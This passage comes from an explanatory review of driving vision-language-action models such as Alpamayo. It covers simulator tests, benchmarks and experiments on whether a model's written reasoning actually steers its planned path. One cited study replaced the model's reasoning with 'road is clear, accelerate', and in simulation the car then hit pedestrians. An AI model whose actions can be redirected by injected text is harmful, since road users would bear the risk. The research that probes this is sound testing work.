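*Patronus* (November 2026) uses a much larger driving VLA, the 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo 1.5, in a hybrid planner. Rule-based software generates paths and removes unsafe ones, and the language model chooses among the rest. The planner drove in closed loop for 36 episodes, totaling about 33 simulated minutes, in one CARLA town in clear weather. Four episodes included a collision. The paper gives no Bench2Drive score. It also doesn't compare the planner with the same planner without its language model, so it cannot show whether the model improved the driving.

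Its audit is still useful because it records how often the model's reasoning affected the driving. The car kept to its default path on 91 per cent of time steps and spent 23 per cent of them waiting for a plan to get unstuck. Only three of eight requests for such a plan led to a manoeuvre. Some of the reasons were mundane. A faulty width check removed every lane change from the available options, long prompts lost their final instructions, and the software did not recognise a sensible answer such as "Nudge to the right" because it accepted only exact keywords.

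### Artificial streets and artificial traffic

Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their conclusions to simulation. They argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness on real roads. The claim that it is necessary is doubtful for a planner trained on real footage, which might fail in CARLA only because rendered animals and road surfaces look different from those in its training data. Conversely, a planner trained in CARLA has learned from a small stock of 3D models and may not handle the far more varied objects on a real street.

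The traffic in CARLA's standard scenarios also follows patterns. Pedestrians appear only when they matter to the task, so a planner can learn to treat any pedestrian as a hazard. Only emergency vehicles ignore the tested car's right of way. When an ordinary car did so in Fail2Drive, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 had noticeably more collisions. A planner trained on real streets would not learn these particular habits, though it may learn others that tests in CARLA cannot reveal.

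Gao and colleagues point out that training a vision-language model to drive can erase abilities it had before. SimLingo is built on a model of about one billion parameters and was trained extensively on simulated streets, which may be why it fails to recognise people on the road. Its results are therefore weak evidence about larger models trained on real driving. They also can't be used to estimate a real-world crash rate, because the mix of scenarios in Fail2Drive does not match how often cars meet hay bales, deer or people walking in the lane.

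## Tests built from recorded camera footage

A recording of a real drive shows real streets, but only from where the car went. If a planner steers a metre further left than the human driver did, the footage no longer matches what the car's cameras would record. AlpaSim, an open-source simulator from NVIDIA, rebuilds the drive as a 3D scene and renders new images from it. Researchers can then run closed-loop tests without CARLA's artificial-looking streets.

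Two results from AlpaSim seem to conflict. NVIDIA's driving VLA Alpamayo-R1 drove better than a version of the same model trained without written reasoning. But in November 2026, a planner with no language model and less than 1% as many parameters scored higher than Alpamayo.

### How AlpaSim rebuilds a drive

AlpaSim represents a street as a large number of 3D Gaussians, soft-edged coloured blobs that each have a position, size, orientation and opacity. Software projects the blobs into the recorded camera views, compares the result with the real images and adjusts the blobs until the two match closely. It can then project the same blobs into a view that no camera recorded. Vehicles and pedestrians in the scene also move.

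NVIDIA tested Alpamayo-R1 on 20-second scenes. During each run, AlpaSim repeated this cycle:

1. Render what the car's cameras would see from its present position.
2. Pass the images to the planner, which outputs a trajectory.
3. Have a controller follow the trajectory, and compute the car's movement with a simple physical model.
4. Move all other road users along their recorded paths (non-reactive traffic).

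Each run ended as soon as the car left the drivable area or had a close encounter with another road user. A wheel over the kerb therefore counts the same as a drive into a wall, and the test doesn't show whether the planner would have recovered. The AlpaSim score is the average distance in kilometres between these events. A second version of the score leaves out close encounters from behind, because traffic that doesn't react to the car can cause them by itself.

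### Where the rendering stops being reliable

As the car moves further from the recorded path, its view includes more surfaces that the cameras captured badly or not at all, and the images develop errors. NVIDIA therefore ignores any event that happens when the car is more than 4 metres from that path.

Four metres is roughly the width of a lane, so the test covers drifting, swerving and most single lane changes. It works less well when the planner makes a different decision from the human. For example, the recorded driver might have waited behind two crashed cars, while the planner goes round them. The tested car is soon more than 4 metres from anywhere the driver went, and if it then hits an oncoming vehicle, the crash doesn't count. *Alpamayo-R1* doesn't report how many events this rule removed, and a planner that strays more often could have more of its failures removed.

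*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) argues that within the 4 metres, the rebuilt scene is close enough to the recording to indicate how a planner would behave in the real world. The paper also replaced AlpaSim's renderer with a model that generates video from the first camera frame and an abstract map of the scene, and four kinds of planner kept the same ranking across 501 scenes. *Instant NuRec* (2026) swapped in a faster way of rebuilding scenes and found that the ranking of five planner configurations did not change. Two random rankings of five planners would match only once in 120 times, so this is unlikely to be luck. But both papers compared one simulator with another and left the rest of AlpaSim unchanged, so an error in its traffic or vehicle physics would affect both versions equally.

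Sim2Val, a method that NVIDIA uses to combine simulated and real test drives, links simulation more directly to the road. *Neural Simulation Approaches for Autonomous Vehicles*, a technical report, says the method reduces the variance of real-world measurements by up to 83 per cent. In the standard statistical technique for this, engineers collect results for the same situations on the road and in simulation, then use extra simulation to make the road estimate more precise. If the two sets of results have a correlation of r, the technique can remove at most a share r² of the variance, so a reduction of 83 per cent would need a close correlation of about 0.91. The 83 per cent figure is the best case, and a correlation across ordinary driving may not hold in rare situations. NVIDIA also drove Alpamayo-R1 on public roads, but reported no failure rate to compare with the simulated one.

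### Reasoning labels tied to a decision

*Alpamayo-R1* found that the reasoning text in earlier training sets was vague. NVIDIA's alternative, a format called Chain of Causation, ties each piece of reasoning to a driving decision and its causes.

The format allows 15 decisions. Seven concern speed, such as yielding or following the car ahead, and eight concern steering, such as shifting within the lane or abandoning a lane change. Each text names at most one decision of each kind and only the causes that directly influenced those decisions. For example, if the car is second in a queue at a red light, the text should give the stopped car ahead as the cause rather than the red light.

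Human labellers produce a text in three steps:

1. Find the moment of decision, usually half a second before the driver changes speed or direction.
2. Watch only the two seconds before that moment and list whatever could influence the driver.
3. Watch the next six seconds, select the decision the driver made, and write a short explanation using only the items on the list.

This order stops labellers from explaining a decision by something that happened after it, such as a pedestrian stepping out. A second person checks every label, and experienced auditors recheck 10 to 20 per cent of them.

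The dataset has 700,000 clips, too many to label by hand, so models such as GPT-5 labelled most of them. These models received the video and the car's movements, including the six seconds after the decision. Their explanations are therefore guesses about why the driver acted, made with knowledge of what the driver did.

NVIDIA also used GPT-5 to check the labels by asking it true-or-false questions about 2,000 samples. The new format scored 132.8 per cent higher than free-form text on whether the stated causes explained the decision. GPT-5 may score text too highly when it or a similar model wrote it, but its answers matched human judgements 92 per cent of the time, which makes a large bias less likely.

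### Three stages of training

Alpamayo-R1 is built on Cosmos-Reason, NVIDIA's vision-language model for robots and vehicles. NVIDIA had 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries to train it on. The recording cars had seven cameras, but the model uses images from only two, both facing forward.

In the first stage, the model learns to describe the car's movement over about the next six seconds as 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature values, instead of as points on the ground. This makes it much harder to produce a path that a car could not follow. A second network, the "action expert", learns to turn random noise into such a sequence in a few steps.

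The second stage teaches reasoning. NVIDIA fine-tunes the model on the labelled clips, so that it writes an explanation and then produces a trajectory.

The third stage is reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers for the same scene, each answer receives a reward, and training makes the better-than-average answers more likely. One reward is a grade from 0 to 5, which a large reasoning model gives for how well the text agrees with the label. Another checks by fixed rules whether the path does what the text describes. The last favours paths that stay close to the human's, avoid collisions and move smoothly. NVIDIA added the rewards one at a time to a version with half a billion parameters:

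| Training | Distance from human path | Reasoning grade | Text matches path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two stages only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| With the reward for reasoning | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| With the reward for matching as well | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| With the reward for safe paths as well | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the reasoning made the text much better, but the paths became slightly less accurate and matched the text less often. Most of the fall in close encounters came from rewarding safe paths directly. The matching reward made the paths match the text more often, although a match does not prove that the text controls the path.

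### What the reasoning added

To measure the effect of reasoning, NVIDIA fine-tuned the same starting model on the same clips in three ways. One version learned only paths. Another also learned to name the car's basic movements, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left". The full version learned to write Chain of Causation reasoning.

In the open-loop test, each model proposed six paths and NVIDIA measured how far the closest one was from the human's. These are the average distances over six seconds, in metres:

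| Test scenes | Parameters | Route given | Path only | Path and movements | Path and reasoning | Gain over path only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 billion | no | 0.971 | 0.988 | 0.955 | 1.6% |
| Ordinary | 0.5 billion | yes | 0.834 | 0.821 | 0.794 | 4.8% |
| Ordinary | 3 billion | no | 0.976 | 0.927 | 0.908 | 7.0% |
| Challenging | 0.5 billion | yes | 0.994 | 0.928 | 0.868 | 12.7% |

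For the same small model with a route, the gain from reasoning is more than twice as large in challenging scenes as in ordinary ones, as supporters of language-model planners predict. But in the challenging scenes, naming the movements without giving causes or explanations brings just over half of that gain. In ordinary scenes, telling the small model its route helps more than reasoning does, cutting the reasoning version's error by 17 per cent.

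Scoring a model on the best of six paths is also generous, since a car can follow only one. In the reinforcement-learning table, the single path that the model ranked most likely has an error of 2.12 metres, more than twice the best-of-six figures.

The closed-loop test used 75 scenes, which NVIDIA chose because they had many road users close to one another and to the car. The models received no route:

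| Measure | Path only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended off the road | 17 ± 3% | 11 ± 2% |
| Runs that ended in a close encounter | 4 ± 3% | 3 ± 2% |
| AlpaSim score (km between events) | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.08 |
| The same, at-fault encounters only | 0.86 ± 0.11 | 0.87 ± 0.18 |

*Alpamayo-R1*'s summary presents these results as a 35 per cent reduction in off-road driving and a 25 per cent reduction in close encounters. With 75 scenes, the off-road rates correspond to about 13 runs without reasoning and 8 with it, a noticeable improvement. The close-encounter rates correspond to about three runs and two, a difference of one run that could easily be chance. Even with reasoning, about one run in seven ended in one of these events.

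The at-fault score barely changed, and it is hard to reconcile with the other numbers. Close encounters make up only 4 of every 21 events for the path-only model, so leaving them all out would raise the distance between events from 0.38 to about 0.47 kilometres, not the reported 0.86. NVIDIA must have counted events for this score differently from how the paper describes, so the score's lack of improvement is difficult to interpret.

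The comparison also can't separate two possible benefits of language. The reasoning model was trained on explanations that contain some of GPT-5's knowledge, and it also writes an explanation each time it plans, while the path-only model does neither. Switching off the text in the trained model, as Ling and colleagues did with SimLingo, would show how much of the gain depends on writing while driving. The writing is quick, taking 70 of the 99 milliseconds that Alpamayo-R1 needs for a plan on a workstation graphics processor.

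In another NVIDIA experiment, using the action expert instead of generating the trajectory piece by piece raised the closed-loop at-fault AlpaSim score from 0.59 to 1.27. This changed closed-loop driving far more than reasoning did, so the design of the path generator can matter more than whether the model reasons in words. The open-loop error fell by only about 5 per cent, from 0.681 to 0.644 metres, which shows that a small open-loop gain can accompany a large closed-loop one.

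### Alpamayo 1.5

NVIDIA released a 10-billion-parameter version of Alpamayo-R1 as Alpamayo 1. Its model card, *Alpamayo R1 10B*, reports an AlpaSim score of 0.73 ± 0.01 on 910 scenes. The paper reports a lower score of 0.50, but on 75 especially difficult scenes, so the difference does not show that the larger model drives better.

Alpamayo 1.5 followed in March 2026. According to NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026), it has the same number of parameters but uses a newer vision-language model, Cosmos-Reason2, and was trained with reinforcement learning. It accepts route instructions in words, such as "turn left in 200m", works with different numbers of cameras and answers questions about the scene. NVIDIA says reinforcement learning particularly improved its reasoning and path accuracy.

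NVIDIA's catalogue page for the model, *Alpamayo 1.5 10B*, doesn't help measure these improvements. It repeats the original paper's percentages, followed by a leftover note to "update the number when have 10B model". Its open-loop figures, 0.994 and 0.868 metres, come from the half-billion-parameter version.

NVIDIA has since released a successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, along with AlpaGym. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* describes AlpaGym as a system for reinforcement learning inside AlpaSim. A model trained this way may score well on AlpaSim partly because it was trained in the same simulator.

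### A small planner without a language model

The planner that overtook Alpamayo comes from KE:SAI, a research group whose members include Andreas Geiger, a co-author of *Fail2Drive*. In KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), the group reports that its planner scores above both Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim. The differences in scale are large:

| | Alpamayo 1 | KE:SAI's planner |
|---|---|---|
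| Parameters | 10 billion | 68 million |
| Training data | 80,000 hours, proprietary | about 1,800 hours, public |
| Language model | yes | no |

The planner takes the car's speed and two images from the front camera, one current and one from a second earlier. It can also take three target points 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead on the intended route. Training takes less than a day on eight data-centre graphics processors.

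KE:SAI's training is designed to prevent two shortcuts. One, known as the copycat problem, is copying the car's own speed, which makes a planner brake too late when the car ahead slows down. Similar copying of past motion lowered PDM-Open's closed-loop score.

The other shortcut is following the target points. In the recordings, the human driver nearly always passes close to them, so steering towards the next point is easier than working out where the road goes. A planner that relies on this shortcut steers towards the point even when it lies off the road.

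KE:SAI's remedy is to withhold each cue until the network can manage without it:

1. Train the network to recognise the road and other road users from the images alone.
2. Add the car's speed and train the planner to drive, still without target points.
3. Add the target points, and leave the part that interprets the images unchanged.

In the last stage, KE:SAI randomly removes each of the three target points 91 per cent of the time. All three are missing in 0.91³, or 75 per cent, of the examples, so the planner must still be able to drive from the images. It then uses the points mainly to choose which way to go at a fork. With the same amount of computing, this worked better than supplying target points from the start.

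Forks in the road cause another problem in the second stage, when the planner isn't given the route. If half the recorded drivers went left and half went right, a network that minimises its average error will steer between the two roads. KE:SAI uses a diffusion planner, which can learn both paths and choose one of them when it drives.

### The seven hours of AlpaSim scenes

About 7 of the 1,800 training hours, or 0.4 per cent, come from AlpaSim's own training scenes. They could matter more than that share suggests, because at 20 seconds each they amount to about 1,260 scenes, enough for a network to adapt to the flaws of rebuilt images.

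The seven hours of AlpaSim scenes in the planner's training data probably don't explain the whole result, because the planner also does well elsewhere. KE:SAI ran it with the same weights on six benchmarks and found it on a par with the best published planners trained only by imitation and without tuning for one benchmark. The AlpaSim scenes could still account for part of its lead over Alpamayo. Measuring how much would require a comparison with the same planner trained without them.

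The other 1,650 hours of NVIDIA recordings probably matter more. They belong to the public dataset from which NVIDIA builds AlpaSim scenes, so the planner was trained on plenty of footage from the same kind of cars and cameras. This does not make the comparison unfair, since Alpamayo was also trained on NVIDIA's recordings, but the result provides little evidence about driving in unfamiliar surroundings.

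### Why the two results are compatible

NVIDIA's experiment compares two versions of one model, Alpamayo, and suggests that it drives better with reasoning than without it. KE:SAI compares two whole systems, which differ in data, size, inputs and training as well as in whether they use language. Even if reasoning improves one system, another can still do better for other reasons.

This is easy to believe because the other effects are large. Changing how Alpamayo generates its path more than doubled its at-fault score, and giving it the route cut its open-loop error by more than reasoning did in ordinary scenes. KE:SAI's planner can receive precise target points, while NVIDIA added route instructions to Alpamayo only in version 1.5. A fair comparison would therefore have to give both systems the same route information.

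KE:SAI's result shows that a planner can beat Alpamayo in AlpaSim without a language model or 80,000 hours of data. It does not show that reasoning is useless, or that the small planner would do better in situations that depend on understanding what people and objects mean. NVIDIA chose its 75 scenes for dense traffic, not for unusual events. In March 2026, NVIDIA announced a separate benchmark for rare road users, erratic or illegal driving, bad weather and sensor faults, which would come closer to testing the claim made for language models.

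A shared contest should make comparisons between whole systems more reliable. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) describes the AlpaSim challenge, which the group organises with NVIDIA and the research laboratory OpenDriveLab. The challenge uses thousands of private scenes from ten countries and gives each team the same number of attempts, which limits overfitting to the test. Planners must fit into 16 gigabytes of graphics memory and should produce ten plans a second. Alpamayo 1 needs at least 24 gigabytes according to its model card, so it would have to use less memory to take part. The challenge will show which planners drive best within those limits, but not what a much larger language model could add.

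### Waymo's rated paths

Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service, has published a dataset of camera images from rare driving situations for end-to-end planners. Human raters scored several possible paths for each test situation, and a planner scores well if its path is close to one they rated highly. In 2025, Poutine, a driving VLA trained with reinforcement learning, won Waymo's challenge on this dataset. *Alpamayo-R1* cites the win as evidence that models with reasoning excel in rare situations. But the leaderboard compares whole systems, so Poutine's success could also come from its data or training.

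Human ratings are a better way to judge a planned path than its distance from the one path the driver took. KE:SAI gives an example in which the recorded car travels at 100 km/h. A planner that stays in its lane but slows to 70 km/h has an average distance error of 18.75 metres. One that keeps its speed and swerves 1.8 metres off the road has an error of 0.90 metres, so the dangerous path looks about twenty times better. Raters can give the slower path a high score and the swerve a low one.

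These ratings still assess a single plan from a position that the human driver reached. If a planner starts to pass a stopped lorry, the rating does not show whether it would finish or abandon the pass halfway, as Hallgarten and colleagues' hybrid planner often did. The rating also leaves out how other drivers would respond and what happens if the next plan arrives late.

Some of this can be tested without a full simulation. The NAVSIM benchmark renders extra images in advance from positions beside the recorded path and at other headings. It then tests how the planner would continue from there, giving more weight to positions that the planner's first plan would probably lead to. In a September 2026 lecture listed in KE:SAI's *Talks*, Geiger reported that these scores agree far better with closed-loop driving than open-loop measures do.

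## Experiments on whether images and stated reasoning control the driving

If a planner handles a rare situation by reasoning about the scene, its plan should depend on both the scene and the reasoning. For example, if researchers erase two crashed cars from the images, the planner should no longer steer round them, and if they change its written reasoning from "go round" to "wait", it should wait. Driving scores can't show whether the plan depends on either, because a planner can also score well by continuing the car's present motion.

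Several groups have therefore removed or altered one input at a time. Most examined only the model's answers to questions or its individual planned paths, and few let the altered plans drive a simulated car.

### Driving questions without pictures

DriveBench tests whether models base their answers on what the cameras show. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) asked 12 vision-language models 1,261 questions about city driving, such as which way a vehicle is moving or what the car should do next. The models answered with clean images, with images damaged in 15 ways (such as by fog, a dead camera or compression errors) and with completely black images.

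GPT-4o lost almost nothing without images. Another language model graded its open answers about planning and gave them 75.75 out of 100 with clean images and 73.21 with black ones. Graders can reward a fluent answer that is wrong, so the multiple-choice questions are a better test. On questions about how an object is moving, guessing would get about 33 per cent right:

| Who answered | Clean images | Black images |
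|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3% | – |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

The questions state which camera shows the object and where it is in the picture, and a model can guess the object's movement from that. For planning questions, general advice such as keeping a safe distance is nearly always acceptable. In the original dataset, "going straight" was also the right answer to 78.6 per cent of the questions about the car's own behaviour, which Xie and colleagues corrected by rebalancing the dataset.

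GPT-4o was equally accurate with and without images, so the images added nothing to its score, although it may have got different questions right in the two conditions. The largest Qwen2-VL and Phi-3 did depend on the images, so such models do not always ignore them. All these models are now old.

People's accuracy dropped noticeably when the images were damaged, while most models' accuracy hardly changed. But when Xie and colleagues mentioned a failed camera in the question, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 12.9 points, and some models began to reply that they could not tell. The models could apparently take the damage into account, but did so only when the question mentioned it. This matters for safety because a planner with a failed camera should slow down without being told, instead of guessing from what usually happens.

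### Altered weather and damaged images

*Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, November 2026) reported a similar test of six small open models, none trained specifically to drive. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights, and software computed the right answers from labels in existing datasets. When given blank images, models often still gave confident driving advice. The researchers also made foggy, rainy and snowy versions of 24 clear scenes without changing anything else in them.

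The models changed their answers in only 13 to 39 per cent of these pairs. This may mean that they often didn't respond to the differences within a pair, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many answers should have changed. Fog, for example, is a reason to change an answer about speed, but not one about the type of road. The measure also counts every change, including those from a right answer to a wrong one.

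Moondream, the model that reacted least to the weather, answered 76 per cent of weather questions correctly when the answer was yes but 46.5 per cent when it was no, so it tended to say yes whatever the picture showed. SmolVLM tended to say no. When Gangisetty and colleagues added "not" to the weather questions, five of the six models scored between 37 and 52 per cent, about the same as guessing or worse. Only Qwen2.5-VL did well, with 73 per cent. At junctions, the models were much better at recognising the general scene than at judging hazards. Moondream, for example, scored 77 per cent on scene questions and 34 per cent on hazard questions.

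A study from October 2026 includes a model built to drive, Alpamayo 1.5. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, added glare, fog, motion blur or blurred patches to the images. The table compares clean images with the worst of the four kinds of damage, on 1,000 questions from French driving theory tests and 1,117 questions about the objects in a street scene:

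| Model | Theory questions, clean → worst | Object questions, clean → worst |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 45.5% → 44.3% | 50.0% → 43.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.8% → 53.8% | 42.1% → 29.5% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 55.2% → 53.3% | 38.0% → 29.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 53.8% → 51.6% | 44.5% → 37.2% |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 50.4% → 50.7% | 35.3% → 36.3% |

Damaging the images made little difference on the theory questions, perhaps because knowledge of traffic rules was enough to answer them or because the important object remained visible. It made much more difference on questions about objects. Alpamayo 1.5's score on those fell by 6.4 points, or about 70 questions, so it was using the images. These results are evidence against the general claim that vision-language models ignore the images.

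Alpamayo 1.5 was the best of the five models at recognising objects in clean images and the worst at driving theory. This fits poorly with the usual argument for language-model planners, that their general knowledge should help in unfamiliar situations, because theory questions come closer to testing that knowledge than object recognition does.

Mammen and colleagues also compared the models' confidence with their accuracy. Glare cut Qwen3.5's accuracy on object questions by 12.6 points and widened the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy from 49.5 to 63.4 points, so its confidence must have stayed at about 92 per cent. Alpamayo 1.5 was better calibrated, and its gap grew only from 19.1 to 21.9 points under glare.

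Some of the weakness can be repaired without training. Visual Evidence Augmentation, a technique that uses a model's own attention to strengthen the relevant parts of an image, raised Alpamayo 1.5's accuracy on clean images by 7.4 points on theory questions and 8.0 on object questions. These gains are larger than the drop from any of the four kinds of damage, so the model had evidently been making poor use of information already in the images. The technique did not help every model, and it lowered Alpamayo 1.5's accuracy by 4.1 points on a third set of questions, which asks for distances and directions across several frames.

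### DriveMind: removing the reasoning, the images and the car's own motion

A model may answer questions badly and still plan well, so Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, studied planned paths. They turned nuPlan recordings into DriveMind, a set of about 50,000 training examples. Each example keeps three things apart: the camera images, a text giving the car's present motion, past positions and route, and an explanation of the human's driving that GPT-4.1 wrote with knowledge of what the driver did next. They then fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different parts missing:

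| What the planner had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 92.6 | 92.4 | 2.2% |
| No reasoning | 92.6 | 92.6 | 2.6% |
| No reasoning and no images | 92.9 | 92.5 | 2.5% |
| Reasoning and images, but no past positions | 82.8 | 87.9 | 5.1% |
| The same, without the car's present motion | 57.7 | 81.3 | 5.3% |
| The same, without the route | 54.6 | 79.2 | 6.6% |

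A planner with no images and no reasoning performed as well as the complete one. Removing all the text about the car's motion and route lowered the open-loop score by 38 points, and the motion text accounted for 35 of them. The model is much larger than PDM-Open but relies on the same faulty shortcut of planning from the car's motion.

The scores cover only the next three seconds, though. A car that keeps its speed and direction for that long will usually be fine, so the test gives images and reasoning little chance to help. Over a 15-second scenario with a red light or a queue, a planner without images would presumably do much worse. The experiment shows that a model needs to learn very little from images to score well on ordinary driving, so a model with a good score may not have learned much from them.

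Each row of the table is also a separately trained model, so the table shows what a planner can be trained without, but not what a finished planner uses. Song and colleagues therefore also altered the inputs of the complete planner. Its closed-loop score was 92.4 with the original inputs, 92.3 when they replaced the images with those of a contradictory scene, and 92.2 when they replaced the decision in its reasoning with an incompatible one from another scenario.

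False information about the car's motion had a far greater effect. The researchers took a version of the planner with extra reinforcement learning and gave it motion data showing the car drifting sideways at 10 per cent of its forward speed. At 10 m/s, this drift would carry the car 3 metres sideways in three seconds. The planned end point moved 5.9 metres on average, about twice what the drift itself would explain. The researchers also mirrored the car's past path, so that a move from the right became a move from the left. In every sample they inspected, the planner then reversed its manoeuvre, while its text still gave correct reasons for the original direction.

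Reinforcement learning did not connect the text to the path. The closed-loop score fell from 92.4 to 91.7, and the planner still followed the false motion data. But the training rewarded only accurate positions, accurate speeds and a properly formatted answer, not agreement between the path and the text. Alpamayo 1.5 is a better test of what training can achieve because NVIDIA did reward that agreement.

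### Two opposite findings about Alpamayo 1.5

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, June 2026) concluded that Alpamayo 1.5's text strongly affects its driving, but *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, September 2026) reported that the text had no measurable influence.

Nguyen and colleagues at Uber ran the model in CARLA and replaced its reasoning with their own text, keeping its images and other inputs the same. As a check, they first removed the model's own text and reinserted it the same way. The path did not change at all, so the method itself does not disturb the driving.

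On an empty street, they then inserted text saying to brake for a car ahead. This shortened the distance a single plan covered in two seconds by 0.39 metres. Text about a pedestrian shortened it by 0.35 metres, and text saying to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. When they inserted the text about the car ahead at every step and let the planner drive, the car it controlled was 20.1 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds.

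The researchers also tested the dangerous reverse case, inserting "road is clear, accelerate" when there was a real obstacle. Without this text, the car always stopped. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. It never hit a stopped car that filled the lane. The text could override the images when the obstacle was small, but not when the obstacle took up most of the view.

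Chembu and colleagues examined one real scene from the nuScenes dataset, in which the car accelerates straight through a green light. They inserted five texts, which called for caution, emergency braking, acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. They repeated this with the images, the car's past motion, or both hidden. In the plotted results, Alpamayo 1.5's five paths lay on top of one another every time. OpenREAD, another driving VLA, produced paths that spread out once the images were hidden.

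| | *VLADriveBench* | *CausalDriveBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | two empty simulated streets, plus scenes with one obstacle | one real junction |
| Images | rendered, unlike the model's training data | real photographs from another company's cars |
| Inserted text | braking or acceleration | braking, caution, acceleration or turns |
| Measure | distance travelled, over repeated runs | appearance of the plotted paths |

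Part of the conflict arises because the results cover different lengths of driving. The 20 metres come from a whole drive with the same text inserted at every step, whereas *CausalDriveBench* tests single plans. For single plans, the figure from Nguyen and colleagues is 0.39 metres, a difference that would be hard to see on a plot of a path tens of metres long.

The accumulated effect is also larger than a constant difference in acceleration would produce. A plan that falls 0.39 metres short after two seconds implies an acceleration about 0.2 m/s² lower. Over 5.9 seconds, that difference would put the car 3.4 metres behind, but the car ended up 20 metres behind. The effect must have grown as the car slowed, perhaps because the model also receives the car's recent motion and tends to continue it.

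Unfamiliar images probably strengthened the text's influence too. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real footage, but the model's licence prevented Nguyen and colleagues from testing it on similar footage. They expect a model to rely more on text when it interprets images poorly, so they call their effect sizes upper bounds. On one empty suburban street, Alpamayo 1.5 reported speed bumps and animals that weren't there and got stuck in all four runs. It finished all four when the researchers told it to accelerate.

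The same argument makes one of the *CausalDriveBench* results puzzling. The text had no visible effect even when the images and motion data were both hidden and it was the only description of the scene. The account of the experiment mentions no check that the inserted text reached the part of the model that produces the path, so a technical fault could explain the result. Another result in the paper suggests that words have some influence. When Chembu and colleagues used the question to describe a change to the scene, Alpamayo 1.5's path stayed essentially the same in only 34 per cent of cases, although some of the path changes in the other cases may be random variation.

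The paper fairly calls the probe an "existence proof" for one scene, but elsewhere it describes reasoning in driving VLAs as ornamental, a general claim that results from one junction cannot support.

### Edited reasoning on familiar roads

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (October 2026), Manalu, Wazir and colleagues used 349 real driving events from NVIDIA's own dataset, with the kind of images that Alpamayo was trained on. They let each model write its reasoning, edited the text, and measured how far the planned path moved.

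Any change of wording can shift a path slightly, even if the meaning stays the same. The researchers therefore also had a language model paraphrase each text, and subtracted the shift that the paraphrase caused. As a yardstick, they blanked the cameras. These are the average distances between the original and the new path, in metres, with the effect of paraphrasing already subtracted from all rows except the last:

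| Change | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 | AutoVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the decision as a different one | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Negate the decision | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Replace the text with meaningless filler | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Delete the text | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| Blank the cameras | 3.24 | 3.28 | 2.58 |

Each of the three changes to the text's meaning moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by about half a metre on average, and by 1.6 to 2.1 metres at its end. That is 14 to 19 per cent of the average effect of blanking the cameras. The text clearly influences the path on roads like those in the model's training data, so the result from the single junction does not hold in general. The influence is modest, which is consistent with the CARLA figures being upper bounds.

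Blanking every camera is far more drastic than changing one sentence, and some edits may call for only a small change of path, so the figures of 14 to 19 per cent don't measure the text's share in the decision. They also don't show whether the path moved in the direction the new text called for. The CARLA experiment does show this for speed, since braking text slowed the car and acceleration text lengthened its plans.

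Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning changed its planned path barely more than paraphrasing it did. In *CausalDriveBench*, too, removing the text made no visible difference as long as the model had its images and motion data. That the model plans almost the same path without any text is compatible with the finding that it responds to text that contradicts the scene. Its own reasoning seems to add little to what the rest of the model has already computed.

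This also bears on NVIDIA's finding that an earlier Alpamayo model drove better with reasoning than a version trained without it. If the path hardly changes without the text, the benefit may come from training on explanations rather than from writing them while driving. But most of the 349 events were presumably ordinary, and the right path in ordinary traffic depends almost entirely on the lane and the car's speed. The text might matter more at an accident site. Repeating the deletion on rare situations in closed loop would settle the question, but nobody has done this yet.

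Manalu and colleagues also compared the unedited text with the unedited path. Alpamayo 1.5's text described a move to the left or right in 155 scenes, but its path ended on that side in only 71 of them. For AutoVLA, the two matched in 66 of 74 scenes. Part of the difference may be an artefact, because Alpamayo's text often describes small shifts within the lane, and a car that shifts slightly right still ends up to the left if the road bends left. Even so, a reader can't rely on Alpamayo's text to predict which way the car will move. This mismatch may help explain why the turning instructions in *CausalDriveBench* had no effect.

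The evidence that the images influence the stated reasoning is more reassuring. In 157 cases, the researchers edited out the object that Alpamayo 1.5 had named as the reason for its decision, along with its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. The new reasoning no longer cited the erased object. The new path did not always carry out the manoeuvre described in the new reasoning. The paper gives examples of this mismatch but does not report how often it occurred.

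### Text that agrees with the driving without causing it

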